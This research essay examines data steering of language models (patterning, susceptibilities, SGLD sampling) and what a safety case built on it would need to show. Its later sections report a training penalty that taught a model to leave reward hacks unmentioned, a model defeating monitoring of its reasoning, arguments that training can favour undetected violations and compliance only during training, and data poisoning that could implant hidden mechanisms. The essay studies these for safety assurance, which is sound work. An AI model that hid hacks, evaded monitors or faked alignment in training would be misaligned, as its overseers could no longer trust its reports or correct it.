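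The analysis found a cluster of preference pairs that rewarded stories about characters whose flatulence kills fish, a behavior few people would think to test for. The trained model readily wrote such stories. The analysis also traced the loss of safeguards to specific pairs. In many of them, the chosen answer complied with a harmful request because the request was framed as fiction.

The repairs are less convincing as evidence for data steering. Goodfire attributes the restored safeguards to training on a "debugged dataset". In the paper, only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones, and it works by adding a term to the training objective, not by changing the data. Filtering could stop the model from learning to comply but could not make it refuse more than before. Bhalla and colleagues also tried inoculation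 prompting but dropped it because they could not get consistent improvements.

Their attempt to remove the fan fiction shows why filtering can fail even when someone has found the relevant examples. They deleted the pairs that matched its typical phrases, but DPO still tended to strengthen the behaviour. They then found a larger cluster of the same stories in data from an earlier training stage. If the model had already learned to write them, other pairs that reward fiction in general could have strengthened the behaviour.

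Side effects were also common. Most methods for reducing one kind of formatting, such as bold type or emoji, reduced the others too. This does little harm here, but the same problem occurred in Wang, Donoway and Murfet's reward model, where an intervention against length also affected how the model scored refusals.

Goodfire also reports a test on a trait the researchers had planted. They added mentions of goblins to 5% of the data, and the trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses. All four of their methods reduced this. But as the paper describes the experiment, the researchers already knew the trait and built their detector from separate examples of it, so the experiment is a much better test of removing a trait than of discovering one.

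A related method traces a behaviour back to the training data responsible for it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, do this using an internal direction that represents the behaviour, instead of individual test answers. This identified the data behind unintended behaviours better than ordinary influence functions did. Simple approximations of the method did at least as well as ordinary influence functions and ran more than 20 times faster. The method could make diagnosis much faster, but someone has to notice the behaviour first.

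### Whether these results refute data steering

Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning are repeatable effects of training data. Researchers can reproduce both with new random seeds and in several families of models, and can remove much of emergent misalignment by adding one sentence to each example. That would be hard to explain if data had little control over what forms inside a network. But the results also show that people can't reliably tell from the content of the examples how they will affect the network. Steering by topic or by appearance assumes that people can, and so does any assurance based on someone having read the data.

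There is limited evidence that steering works once developers measure the network's response instead of guessing it. Inoculation prompting works against traits that researchers already know about. OpenAI's persona features can give an early warning, but only once fine-tuning has begun. Goodfire's method makes predictions before training, but they are less accurate for the rare, specific behaviours that people are least likely to anticipate.

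A fair test would repeat the expert survey with measurements in place of opinions. One team would prepare narrow datasets, some harmless, some like the insecure code, and some written by a biased teacher. Before anyone trained a model on them, a second team would use feature activity or susceptibilities to predict how each dataset would change a model's answers to unrelated questions. The second team would not be told which dataset was which, so it would have to choose its observables without knowing what to look for, as a developer with a new dataset does.

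## Whether the measurements track the mechanism, even when training aims at them

Predictions based on susceptibilities can fail even when developers have chosen the right observables. SGLD may sample the posterior badly, ordinary training may not follow the posterior, and a measurement made on one network may not hold for the next. An accurate measurement may also stop being informative once developers train towards it.

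### How SGLD goes wrong

SGLD takes steps of a fixed size, and the size affects the answer. Suppose a single weight w has a posterior proportional to exp(−kw²/2), so its variance should be 1/k. Ignoring the extra noise from small batches, each step multiplies w by (1 − sk/2) and adds noise of variance s. The variance v of the samples therefore settles where

v = (1 − sk/2)²·v + s

which gives

v = 1 / (k(1 − sk/4))

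If sk = 0.4, the variance is 11% too high, however long the chain runs. The error can be larger for susceptibilities than for the LLC. The average loss, which determines the LLC estimate, is proportional to v here. But the covariance of two quantities that both grow with w² is proportional to v², so it is 23% too high. The error is larger for weights with larger k, so no single correction factor removes it.

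Smaller steps reduce this error but explore flat directions slowly. If a second weight's k is 1,000 times smaller, 20,000 steps of the same size give only about two independent samples of it. Strengthening the pull towards w* would speed up the sampling, but the samples would reflect the pull more than the loss.

Real networks are harder than this example because their landscapes are degenerate, meaning that in some directions the loss stays flat or rises more slowly than the square of the distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the usual proofs that SGLD converges assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance. Even a loss of w⁴ breaks that limit. Apart from the noise, each step changes w by −2snβw³. If w² is above 1/(snβ), the step carries w past zero to a point further from zero than where it started. The next step overshoots by more,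 and the chain diverges.

In practice chains are short and start at a minimum, so they may still give the right answer near it. To find out, Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices and whose exact LLC is known. The largest had about 100 million weights. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but a significant share of SGLD's estimates diverged at the step sizes where it was accurate. A variant called RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adapts the step for each weight to the recent size of its gradients, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked LLCs correctly more often.

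SGLD estimated the LLC accurately at typical solutions but consistently underestimated it at the most degenerate ones. This could distort a comparison between two rules. In the bracket task, for example, SGLD may exaggerate counting's advantage if counting is the more degenerate solution. The RMSProp variant overestimates the LLC at typical solutions.

The true values for attention heads in a four-layer language model are unknown, but the RMSProp variant gave consistent curves over training and SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp variant failed visibly, while SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number.

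*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, a slower sampler that corrects the step-size error by rejecting some of its steps. The two gave similar LLC estimates on datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, which is somewhat reassuring. But both this comparison and the deep linear benchmark test the LLC, which is an average, while patterning relies on covariances. A more direct check would be to repeat the bracket measurements with the RMSProp variant and see whether it picks out the same kinds of string.

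### Odds of 200,000 to one

Even a perfect sampler would describe only the posterior, and the bracket task shows how far ordinary training can depart from it. With 200,000 training strings and equal losses, a rule whose LLC is lower by 1 should have posterior odds of about 200,000 to 1. If training followed the posterior, practically every network would learn the same rule, but Wang and Murfet's 100 networks trained on the original data were mixed, with an average out-of-distribution accuracy of 0.310.

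For a rough comparison, suppose 31 of these networks had learned nesting and 69 had learned counting, making the odds 2.2 to 1 in favor of counting. Any one of the following would reconcile those odds with the formula.

| Possible explanation | What it would take |
|---|---|
| The LLCs are nearly equal | A difference of 0.07 instead of 1 |
| Nesting has a slightly lower loss | A difference of 0.00006 per string |
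| Terms that the formula omits favour nesting | A factor of about 90,000 |
| Training behaves as if it had less data | About two effective examples instead of 200,000 |

The last of these is hard to believe. Nearly equal LLCs would be quite a coincidence, given how much the estimates differed between stages of the grid task.

A difference in loss is much more plausible. If a counting network is confidently wrong on three strings that a nesting network gets right, with a loss of 4 on each, its average loss is higher by 0.00006. Networks that are only 99% accurate can easily differ by more than that. But nesting networks could just as easily make such errors, which would make the mixed results even harder to explain.

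The omitted terms could matter too. In the formula that Wang and Murfet use, the log log n term depends on the multiplicity, a second number that describes the geometry around a solution. A difference of one in multiplicity changes the odds by a factor of log n, which is about 12 at n = 200,000. The remainder is bounded, but it isn't necessarily small at that n.

The simplest explanation is that training does not sample from the posterior. The posterior covers all weight settings, whereas SGD starts from one setting and usually ends in a basin it can reach from there. In Li and colleagues' experiments, changing only the starting weights or the order of the data could switch a network from one rule to the other. Such switches are expected if the outcome depends on the path SGD takes, but they would almost never happen if training sampled from a posterior with odds of 200,000 to 1.

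Wang and Murfet count their results as evidence that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours, because interventions derived from the posterior had the predicted effects under SGD. These results support the direction of the prediction but not its size. A better test would be to train 100 networks on each of several bracket datasets and compare the log odds of counting with the estimated difference in LLC. If SGD followed the posterior, the log odds would rise by about 12 for each unit of difference. A much smaller but consistent slope would still be useful, because developers could measure it once and use it to predict how many networks will learn each rule.

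### Whether a measurement carries over to another run

Patterning measures one network and then trains a different one. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) examines the related question of whether two networks that look alike inside will also respond alike to further training.

Truong trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 97, using two strengths of weight decay, and saved checkpoints during training. Truong then continued training from each of 114 checkpoints six times, three times as normal and three times with the weight decay tripled for the first 200 steps. Each normal run was paired with a tripled run that used the same batches, so any difference between them came from the extra weight decay. The response was the difference between the paired runs in the logarithm of the test loss after 500 steps.

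To measure reproducibility, Truong compared how much the response varied between checkpoints with how much it varied between repeats from the same checkpoint:

ρ = (variance between checkpoints) / (variance between checkpoints + variance between repeats)

At 500 steps this ratio was 0.1334 / (0.1334 + 0.0094), or 0.934, so nearly all the variation came from the checkpoints rather than chance. The ratio fell to 0.59 after 1,000 steps and 0.53 after 2,000, because the variation between repeats grew faster than the variation between checkpoints.

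Truong then tried to predict the response from 15 internal measurements, such as how concentrated the weight matrices are and how the gradient is oriented relative to the weights. Within a run, these measurements provided some information beyond the loss and the overall size of the weights. The predictions correlated with the actual responses at 0.33 to 0.46, after adjusting for run averages.

The evidence was weaker across runs. The task was to match each checkpoint with one from an independently trained network that would respond similarly. Adding the internal measurements reduced the gap between the matched responses by 16.1%. Truong compared this reduction with those from placebos, which kept the part of each measurement that the losses and weight size could predict and shuffled the rest between runs. The typical placebo reduced the gap by 12.9%, and 30% of placebos did at least as well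 as the real measurements.

This negative result covers only one set of measurements and does not prove that nothing carries over. The test could reliably detect a signal only if it was almost eight times as strong as the one the measurements appeared to contain. Truong also disturbed the optimiser instead of the data, used a single small task, and did not use susceptibilities.

Patterning may also need less than Truong's test requires. It needs only data that push two networks in the same direction, and does not have to identify two networks in the same state. The best evidence is that Wang and colleagues reused one model's data weights on two other Gemma models with similar results, although the effect on Llama was much smaller.

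Still, Truong points out that research on susceptibilities has not compared differences between networks with the variation between independent continuations. The fall in reproducibility is also a concern, because patterning is meant to influence an entire training run, not just the next 500 steps.

Wang and Murfet's bracket measurements would allow a similar comparison. They measured susceptibilities around 30 networks, which ranged from almost pure counting to almost pure nesting. If the values for individual strings agree much less between networks that follow the same rule than between repeated chains on one network, the measurements describe particular networks more than the rule.

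### A penalty that taught a model not to mention its shortcuts

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut the developers did not intend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

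Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell only from 89 to 80. Judging by the wording would have suggested a large improvement while the problem was getting worse. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to leave hacks unmentioned, though it comes from only one pair of runs.

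Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains why penalties can have this effect. Suppose breaking a rule earns an extra reward G, and a monitor catches the violation with probability d and deducts P. Breaking the rule then pays whenever

G > dP

With G = 1 and P = 5, for example, violations raise the expected reward if the monitor catches fewer than one in five. Training can raise the expected reward by making the model comply or by making its violations harder to detect. Baum concludes that a better monitor helps but does not remove the incentive, and that more training can make a model less safe by making it better at evading the monitor.

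### The same function with a different LLC

Training could also change a measure of internal structure without changing what the network does. Consider a deep linear network that multiplies a two-number input by a 2×2 matrix W₁ and then by another, W₂, and suppose the correct output is always zero. If W₁ is zero and W₂ is the identity matrix, the loss rises with the square of each of the four entries of W₁ and is flat in the other four directions, so the LLC is 4/2 = 2. If both matrices are zero, the network still always outputs zero, but the formulas in Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark give an LLC of 1.5.

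Both settings produce zero for every input, so they generalise identically. A penalty on the LLC could move the weights from one to the other, and the lower LLC would indicate a simpler network even though its behaviour had not changed. A change in the LLC is therefore not enough to show that a network has adopted a different rule. Researchers also need to test its behaviour or look directly for the mechanism.

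### The dispute over training on interpretability

These problems bear on a disagreement about whether developers should use interpretability to guide training or only to check the result. Goodfire favors using it to guide training. Its researchers used internal features to find what a preference dataset would teach, then tried to prevent the unwanted effects.

Wang and Murfet also want to use internal measurements to shape training. Most methods for choosing data optimize only a total loss or a benchmark score. To control which mechanism forms, developers need some information about mechanisms while they can still affect the outcome.

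Critics worry that if developers train a model until an internal measure looks good, the measure can no longer serve as independent evidence that the model is good. According to Google's report, quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the accidental penalty as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

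Monitors can fail even if they are kept out of training. According to thezvi, Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, though doing so lowers its performance on hard tasks. He suspects that training may put indirect pressure on the reasoning even when developers avoid direct pressure.

The two sides may be worried about different uses of the measurements. Developers can look at features to decide which dataset to fix, or they can reward a network at every step for producing certain features. Developers could also train with one measure and check the result with another, as long as the two can fail independently. Two probes of the same feature would probably fail together.

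### Why choosing data once is less exposed

A continuous penalty includes the measure in every training step, so if some change to the weights satisfies the measure without removing the problem, gradient descent can find it. When developers choose data once before training, the measure affects only the dataset. The new network is then trained to lower its loss on that data, and nothing in its gradient favours weights that make a mechanism harder to detect with SGLD.

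Patterning, as researchers have used it so far, is therefore less exposed to this problem than the penalty in Google's experiment. Measurement errors can still distort the choice of training data, because the examples with the most extreme estimated susceptibilities often have the largest errors. But these errors exist before the new training starts, and the network does not learn to make them worse.

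The advantage shrinks if developers repeat the process. If they retrain 16 times with different targets, get 16 equally good networks, and keep the one that scores best on a measure whose random error has a standard deviation of one point, that network will look about 1.8 points better than it is. Adjusting the data throughout training, as Wang and Murfet propose for future work, would give the measure even more influence over the result. The adjustments would continue until the measure reached its target, whether or not the mechanism had changed, even though the network would receive no gradient from the measure.

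The source of the data matters too. Suppose developers collect a model's own answers, discard those that a monitor flags for mentioning cheating, and train on the rest. The first training step pushes the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for passing the monitor and 0 for failing. This is a data intervention, but it could teach the model to keep quiet about cheating, just as the penalty did. Choosing from existing bracket strings or preference pairs does not carry this particular risk.

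### Models that recognise when they are in training

Patterning treats a network as a passive learner whose weights respond to whatever data it receives, which may not be true of some language models. Baum argues that an agent that can tell alignment training from task training can learn to follow safety rules only during alignment training. According to thezvi, Argon is much more aware of being evaluated than earlier models were, though it is unclear how much this affects its behaviour.

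This matters most in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own actions. A model that gave the rewarded answer only to stop training from removing an existing goal would get the same reward as one that shared the developers' aim. The update would then make that answer more likely, and perhaps also the reasoning that led to it.

A model has much less opportunity to do this when the dataset is fixed, as it has been in the patterning experiments so far, because it can't choose which preference pairs it sees. But a model that recognises its training may use that knowledge to interpret new examples, so susceptibilities measured on a simpler model could predict its response poorly.

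Developers could look for such an effect by training a model on the same reinforcement-learning tasks, with and without telling it that the episodes are part of training, and comparing what it learns. They would also need to read its reasoning for signs that it chose its answers with training in mind. A penalty like the one in Google's experiment could remove those signs.

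## What a safety claim based on data steering would have to show

Developers who shape a model through its training data may eventually want to claim that this has made the model safe. Engineers in other industries support such claims with safety cases, and AI developers have begun to write them too. The published examples and the criticism of them give a good idea of what a case based on data steering would need.

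### How a safety case works

A safety case divides a claim about a system into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The claim that a train can stop safely might rest on the claims that its brakes can stop it within a set distance and that they engage automatically if a part fails. Track tests would support the first of these, and a design analysis would support the second. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim could be false despite the evidence. For example, if all the tests took place on dry track, the brakes might still fail on ice.

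*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Interest in applying them to advanced AI has grown since 2024, when the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety policies.

Google DeepMind published a detailed example in 2025, arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a model would need both awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause such harm. Its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

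Six outside reviewers then spent about four person-months reviewing this case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises its clear structure but reports serious gaps. The case did not define severe harm or make clear whether "the model" included its tools and memory. It also assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and supported this with little more than an analogy to company employees. As counterexamples, the reviewers cited two accidents that required no stealth. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

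The reviewers also wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. An argument that a model is unable to do something weakens as models improve, and this case relied on the model lacking some abilities that developers are deliberately improving. A case based on data steering would argue that the model's training data kept it from forming a mechanism that would make it deceive people, even though it may be able to.

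Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases argue mostly from tests of a finished model, and they want the cases to cover development decisions too. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. One decision they would include for AI is changing the pretraining data to limit dangerous knowledge, so a record of data interventions would fit well in such a safety case.

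Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that a polished safety case no longer proves that anyone understands the system, partly because AI can now help write it. They propose that developers list every simplification in the argument and show that each is "true enough" for the decision. For patterning, the list would include linear response and the assumption that ordinary training follows the posterior. Since researchers have used reweightings far outside the linear range, they would have to show that the calculated direction alone is reliable enough.

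Company practice is looser than either proposal. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's safety policy now calls for a risk report on threats, evidence and safeguards every three to six months, but the company can change the policy at any time.

### Why steering might justify more confidence than testing

The most ambitious attempt to develop such arguments is at Resolution, a nonprofit that Murfet and other researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team founded in 2026. Resolution thinks the AI companies' experimental programmes are unlikely to give anyone good grounds for confidence before the companies train a superintelligent system. It wants principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in situations developers control will carry over to situations they don't control. It describes its projects as bets, "all of which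 could fail".

Data steering is attractive as a basis for safety claims because developers choose the data before the model exists. Testing usually happens later, when the model may already have a dangerous ability and may detect that it is being tested. If the mechanism behind that ability never formed, no untried prompt can trigger it, and developers do not have to remove it.

Patterning also requires developers to specify a numerical target before training. If they published the target, outsiders could check whether the new network had changed as intended. In the bracket task, Wang and Murfet tried to favour nesting, and more networks did learn it, but the LLC of the counting networks moved the wrong way. Anyone who looked only at the networks' answers would have missed that the method had not worked as planned.

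The largest potential benefit is being able to predict how a system will behave on inputs nobody has tested, and knowledge of the mechanism could in principle support such predictions. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want training to become an engineering process that gives developers enough control over a system's behavior in its intended environment, even if that differs from the training environment.

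Wang and Murfet also suggest how steering might reduce power-seeking. Resources and control are useful in many environments, so a general tendency to seek them may be simpler for a network to represent than the best strategy for each task. If so, the posterior could assign more probability to the tendency even though it earns less reward, and developers could look for data that raise its LLC. Nobody has tested this, and Wang and Murfet call their proposed uses in alignment "prospective".

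### Six premises that must all hold

Suppose a company wants to use an AI coding assistant internally. It claims that the assistant will not hide security flaws from the people who review its code, because its training data prevented the mechanism for hiding them from forming. The claim depends on six premises:

1. Developers can specify the mechanism.
2. They can measure whether a network contains it.
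3. The data intervention reliably prevents it.
4. Side effects stay within stated limits.
5. The mechanism determines whether the assistant hides flaws in actual use.
6. The result survives later training.

The argument fails if any one of these six premises is false, so each needs stronger support than the conclusion does. If each premise has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can be as high as 30%. To guarantee that this chance is no more than 5%, the average chance per premise would have to be at most about 0.8%.

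### Specifying the mechanism

Wang and Murfet propose expressing safety requirements as limits on how a network responds to data. Their example for honesty is that no component should respond to patterns of deception. A developer would collect passages that contain deception, measure the network's response to them, and aim to reduce it.

This target would not distinguish deceiving people from recognising deception. A good coding assistant has to notice a concealed flaw to report it, so a network that did not respond to such flaws would be worse at its job and might be no more honest.

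Their example for robustness, that the network's computations should not differ much between two kinds of data, fits the assistant better. The developer could compare requests where the model expects a review with requests where it does not. But someone would still have to decide which differences matter, because some may be harmless, such as writing more comments for a reviewer, and a small difference could be the dangerous one.

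Wang and Murfet acknowledge that specification is difficult, but think it may be easier than specifying good behaviour through training data alone. They suggest studying known cases of misalignment and recording the internal signature of each. Models fine-tuned on insecure code would be an obvious starting point. A signature recorded this way might not appear in a model that hides flaws for a different reason.

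A safety claim would need a numerical definition of the trait being steered, such as deception, that works on networks its designers have never seen. For deception, the definition would have to distinguish networks that hide flaws in their code from networks that write equally flawed code by mistake. Researchers have workable targets for the induction circuit, the two bracket rules and a reward model's preference for long answers, but nothing comparable for deception or power-seeking.

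Resolution makes a similar point about its own approach, saying that singular learning theory might provide "the knobs" for influencing a model but "not the settings for those knobs". The hope is to get the settings from scalable oversight, a set of methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge. In one such method, debate, AI systems argue opposing sides and a judge decides between them.

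These methods produce judgements about answers, which developers would have to translate into a target for the network's internals. They could avoid this by using the loss on the judged answers as the observable, much as Wang, Donoway and Murfet used benchmark losses for their reward model. But the target would then describe behaviour again, and developers would lose the claim about a mechanism, which was their reason for using patterning.

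### Measuring that the mechanism is absent

Showing that a network contains a mechanism is easier than showing that it does not. Researchers can show that a network has a circuit for hiding flaws by finding the circuit and confirming what it does. If they find none, the network may still hide flaws in a way they did not look for. Ruling out every other way almost requires a complete explanation of the network.

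Two of the leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes Anthropic's shift towards work likely to improve safety within 18 months. The reasons include the difficulty of giving a complete account of those mechanisms and the need to investigate recent misbehaviour by AI systems. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report a similar move at Google DeepMind away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Both teams still study the inside of models, but a safety case cannot assume that a full explanation will soon be available.

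Some researchers are more hopeful. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, using modern AI tools, found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Nanda replies that a neuron with a clear meaning could still contribute to something harmful when active alongside others. This is a serious problem for any claim that a model lacks something harmful, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of neurons.

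A more modest standard would be to know how often the measurement misses the mechanism. Researchers could train networks that contain the mechanism in many different forms, and have a separate team count the misses. The developer could then state the chance of a miss for mechanisms similar to those in the test networks. No one has published such a rate for susceptibilities. Susceptibility measurements do pick out known structures in small networks, and Wang and Murfet report preliminary ones in models with around a billion parameters.

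### Preventing it every time

The best evidence of reliability so far comes from the bracket task, where all 100 networks trained on the almost-nested data learned to count. A simple calculation shows how much this proves. If a fraction p of training runs are exceptions, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

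p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate of exceptions were any higher, the chance of finding none in n networks would be less than one in twenty.

| Independent runs without an exception | 95% upper limit on the rate of exceptions |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The limit for Wang and Murfet's experiment may be well above 3%, because their 100 networks combined only 10 random seeds with 10 orderings of the data. If the seed alone decided which rule a network learned, the ten networks that shared a seed would all give the same result, and the experiment would amount to 10 independent runs, with a limit of about 26%. Li and colleagues found that both the starting weights and the order of the data can matter, so the right limit is probably between 3% and 26%. Wang and Murfet's networks trained on the original data could help narrow that range, because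 they did not all learn the same rule. Researchers could check how much more often two of these networks agree if they share a seed or an ordering.

Neither limit applies to a frontier model. The calculation covers further runs of the same process, in which a small transformer learns to classify brackets from the same dataset. A frontier model has a different architecture, far more data and several stages of training. The formula doesn't connect the two, so the connection would have to come from a tested theory or a trend across many model sizes.

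The 100 runs also tested one dataset rather than the method that produced it. To make that dataset, Wang and Murfet measured the networks and chose the kind of string to add, and they did this only once. To estimate how often patterning works, researchers would have to repeat the whole procedure on new problems. After ten successes in a row, the upper limit on the failure rate for similar problems would still be 26%.

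Even with a well-supported rate of exceptions, a developer would not know whether its own model contains the unwanted mechanism. Companies train one frontier model and give copies of it to all their users, so a 3% rate means a 3% chance that every copy has the mechanism. The developer would therefore have to examine the model itself, which depends on the measurements discussed above.

The direction of the result matters too. Steering was perfectly consistent only towards counting, the rule a developer would presumably want to avoid.

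Adequate evidence would be many complete repetitions on different tasks and model sizes, with predictions published before training and a failure rate that does not rise with model size. Resolution could provide some of this evidence. It has a $160 million grant, $52 million of which depends on hiring and computing needs, and plans small and medium-sized experiments but "no large training runs". Evidence from the largest models would therefore have to come mainly from the companies that train them.

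### Keeping side effects within limits

If developers want to preserve something, they can add it to the patterning equation as an observable with a target of zero change. This requires more measurement, makes some targets harder to reach, and protects only what they add. In the reward-model experiment, researchers noticed the worse performance on harmless requests because the benchmark happened to have a category for them.

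Describing the system's use narrowly makes the problem easier to manage. Google DeepMind's case covered "internal deployment", and its reviewers could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or a company of about 185,000 people that runs services such as Gmail and Android. For the coding assistant, the developer could list the programming languages, projects and tools the assistant may work with, and limit the claim to those.

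Adequate evidence would come from tests chosen by people who do not know what the intervention was meant to change, with limits on side effects set beforehand. The tests would also have to be large. Suppose the developer promises that no ability will fall by more than two percentage points. On 1,000 questions with accuracy near 50%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.2 points if their mistakes are unrelated, so a test of that size could not show that the promise was kept. Published experiments usually report some side effects, but none sets such limits in advance.

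### Linking the mechanism to behaviour in use

Even if the mechanism is absent and nothing else has changed, the assistant might still hide flaws by another route. For example, a project file could contain an instruction to leave a flaw unmentioned, and the assistant might follow it without any tendency of its own to deceive. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had a comparable weakness, since they could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

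To support this premise, researchers would have to add and remove the mechanism in trained networks and show that the rate of hidden flaws rises and falls with it. They would need to do this on tasks unlike those used to find the mechanism, and under the conditions in which the company will use the assistant. OpenAI's experiments with persona features come closest, because adding or subtracting one feature changed how misaligned the model was. Li and colleagues' results show what can go wrong, since many of the attention heads they studied predicted a network's rule without implementing it. Wang and Murfet say the connection between their observables and safety properties needs further study.

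The claim also covers only one kind of harm. An assistant that never hides anything could still write a faulty update like CrowdStrike's. A company would need separate arguments about ordinary mistakes, misuse by employees and outside attacks before it could call the system safe.

### Surviving later training

In patterning experiments so far, researchers have changed the data once and then examined the finished network. A commercial model goes through more training after pretraining, and its developer may update it for months after release. Any of these steps could create the mechanism that the changed data had prevented.

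The evidence from other data interventions is mixed on whether effects last as training continues. The effect of documents about well-behaved AI lasted through assistant training, but the effect of documents about badly behaved AI changed. The effect of removing text about biological threats withstood a good deal of further training on the subject. The effect of Rosser and colleagues' calculated edits faded with longer training.

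To support this premise, the developer would have to repeat the measurements after every stage of training and every update. The case should also name the changes that would invalidate it, as the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case recommended. These could include fine-tuning on a new kind of data or giving the assistant long-term memory, which can change its behaviour even though its weights stay the same. Anyone can continue training an open-weight model, so the claim for such a model could hold only up to a stated amount of tampering.

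### One group of researchers and a tool with two uses

Wang and Murfet co-wrote both papers that test patterning, so most of the direct evidence for steering by measured internal response comes from the people who developed it. Many independent groups have shown that data affect what a network learns, but most chose the data by topic or by a simple rule. The closest independent test of a calculated intervention is Rosser and colleagues' influence-function edits, which had little effect on language models.

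This weakness would be fairly easy to correct. The bracket networks are small, so another team could repeat the experiment with a different sampler and its own choice of strings. The review of Google DeepMind's case also shows that six people working one day a week for three months can find substantial problems in a safety argument.

Someone could use the same methods to implant a harmful mechanism. Training on the almost-nested strings eliminated the nesting rule, but an auditor who checked their labels would have found nothing wrong. Barrett and colleagues warn that attacks on the assurance process can themselves lead to harm. An attacker who knew a developer's targets could try to choose data that satisfied them while producing something else.

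Such an attack would be difficult at present because the attacker would need networks that already contain the harmful mechanism, a lot of computing power, and control over much of the training data. In the bracket task, the added strings made up about 18% of the dataset. An employee or a major data supplier might have that much control, but someone posting text on the internet probably would not. A safety case should therefore record what the data contain, where they came from, and who could change them.

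Resolution intends to publish openly by default, after checking whether a result could be misused. The check is sensible, but if the most effective steering methods are also the most dangerous to release, withholding them would prevent outsiders from reproducing the results. The lack of independent reproduction is the biggest gap in the evidence.

Critics can also argue that developers do not need such a demanding method. Nanda and colleagues observe that simple approaches such as fine-tuning or improving the data are often enough. Improving the data is itself a data intervention, so this is an objection to calculating the change from susceptibilities, not to data steering in general. The evidence on reward models supports this objection, since carefully checked preference data produced much better benchmark scores than patterning did, though it took a lot of human labour.

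Simple methods also have limits. Nanda and colleagues note that sufficiently realistic training data is very hard to write for models that recognise when they are being evaluated. They write that changing the model's activations directly has "complementary strengths" in such cases.

A safety case for patterning depends mainly on whether measuring susceptibilities adds evidence that a less demanding method cannot provide. Without these measurements, a well-chosen dataset may lower the rate of hidden flaws just as much, but the developer could show this only through behavioural tests. Patterning would be worth the extra effort if it also gave reliable knowledge of the mechanism. Today, the evidence for the premises about measurement and behaviour in use is too weak to show that it does.

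### Claims that steering could support sooner

A developer could make a more limited claim that avoids most of the six premises. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes comparative arguments among the types used in safety cases. In a comparative argument, a developer infers that a system is safe by showing that it is no worse than some baseline. Data steering suits such arguments because researchers can train the same model with and without the intervention. A company could already claim that, on a named benchmark, its reward model favours long chat answers less than one trained on the unaltered data. Such a claim would be useful only if the baseline is acceptable or the improvement is large enough to matter.

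Steering could also help explain why a known problem occurred and why it should not return. Researchers traced the reward model's worst side effect to one group of training pairs, then removed most of that effect by restoring the pairs' weights. After an incident, a developer could present similar evidence that the suspected examples contributed to the behaviour, without having to explain the whole network.

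Filtering supports a different kind of claim, that a model lacks particular knowledge. A body of facts is easier to specify than a tendency to deceive, and developers can test directly how much training it takes to restore the knowledge. The evidence in *Deep Ignorance* would fit into a safety case for an open-weight model if the case also addressed attackers who supply the missing facts in a prompt.

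A data intervention could be one of several protections for the coding assistant. Suppose it leaves a 10% chance that the assistant has the mechanism for hiding flaws, and a later inspection of the network would miss that mechanism 10% of the time. If the two failures are independent, the company has a 1% chance of deploying an assistant with an undetected mechanism, but the chance stays at 10% if the inspection misses exactly the forms of the mechanism that the intervention fails to prevent.

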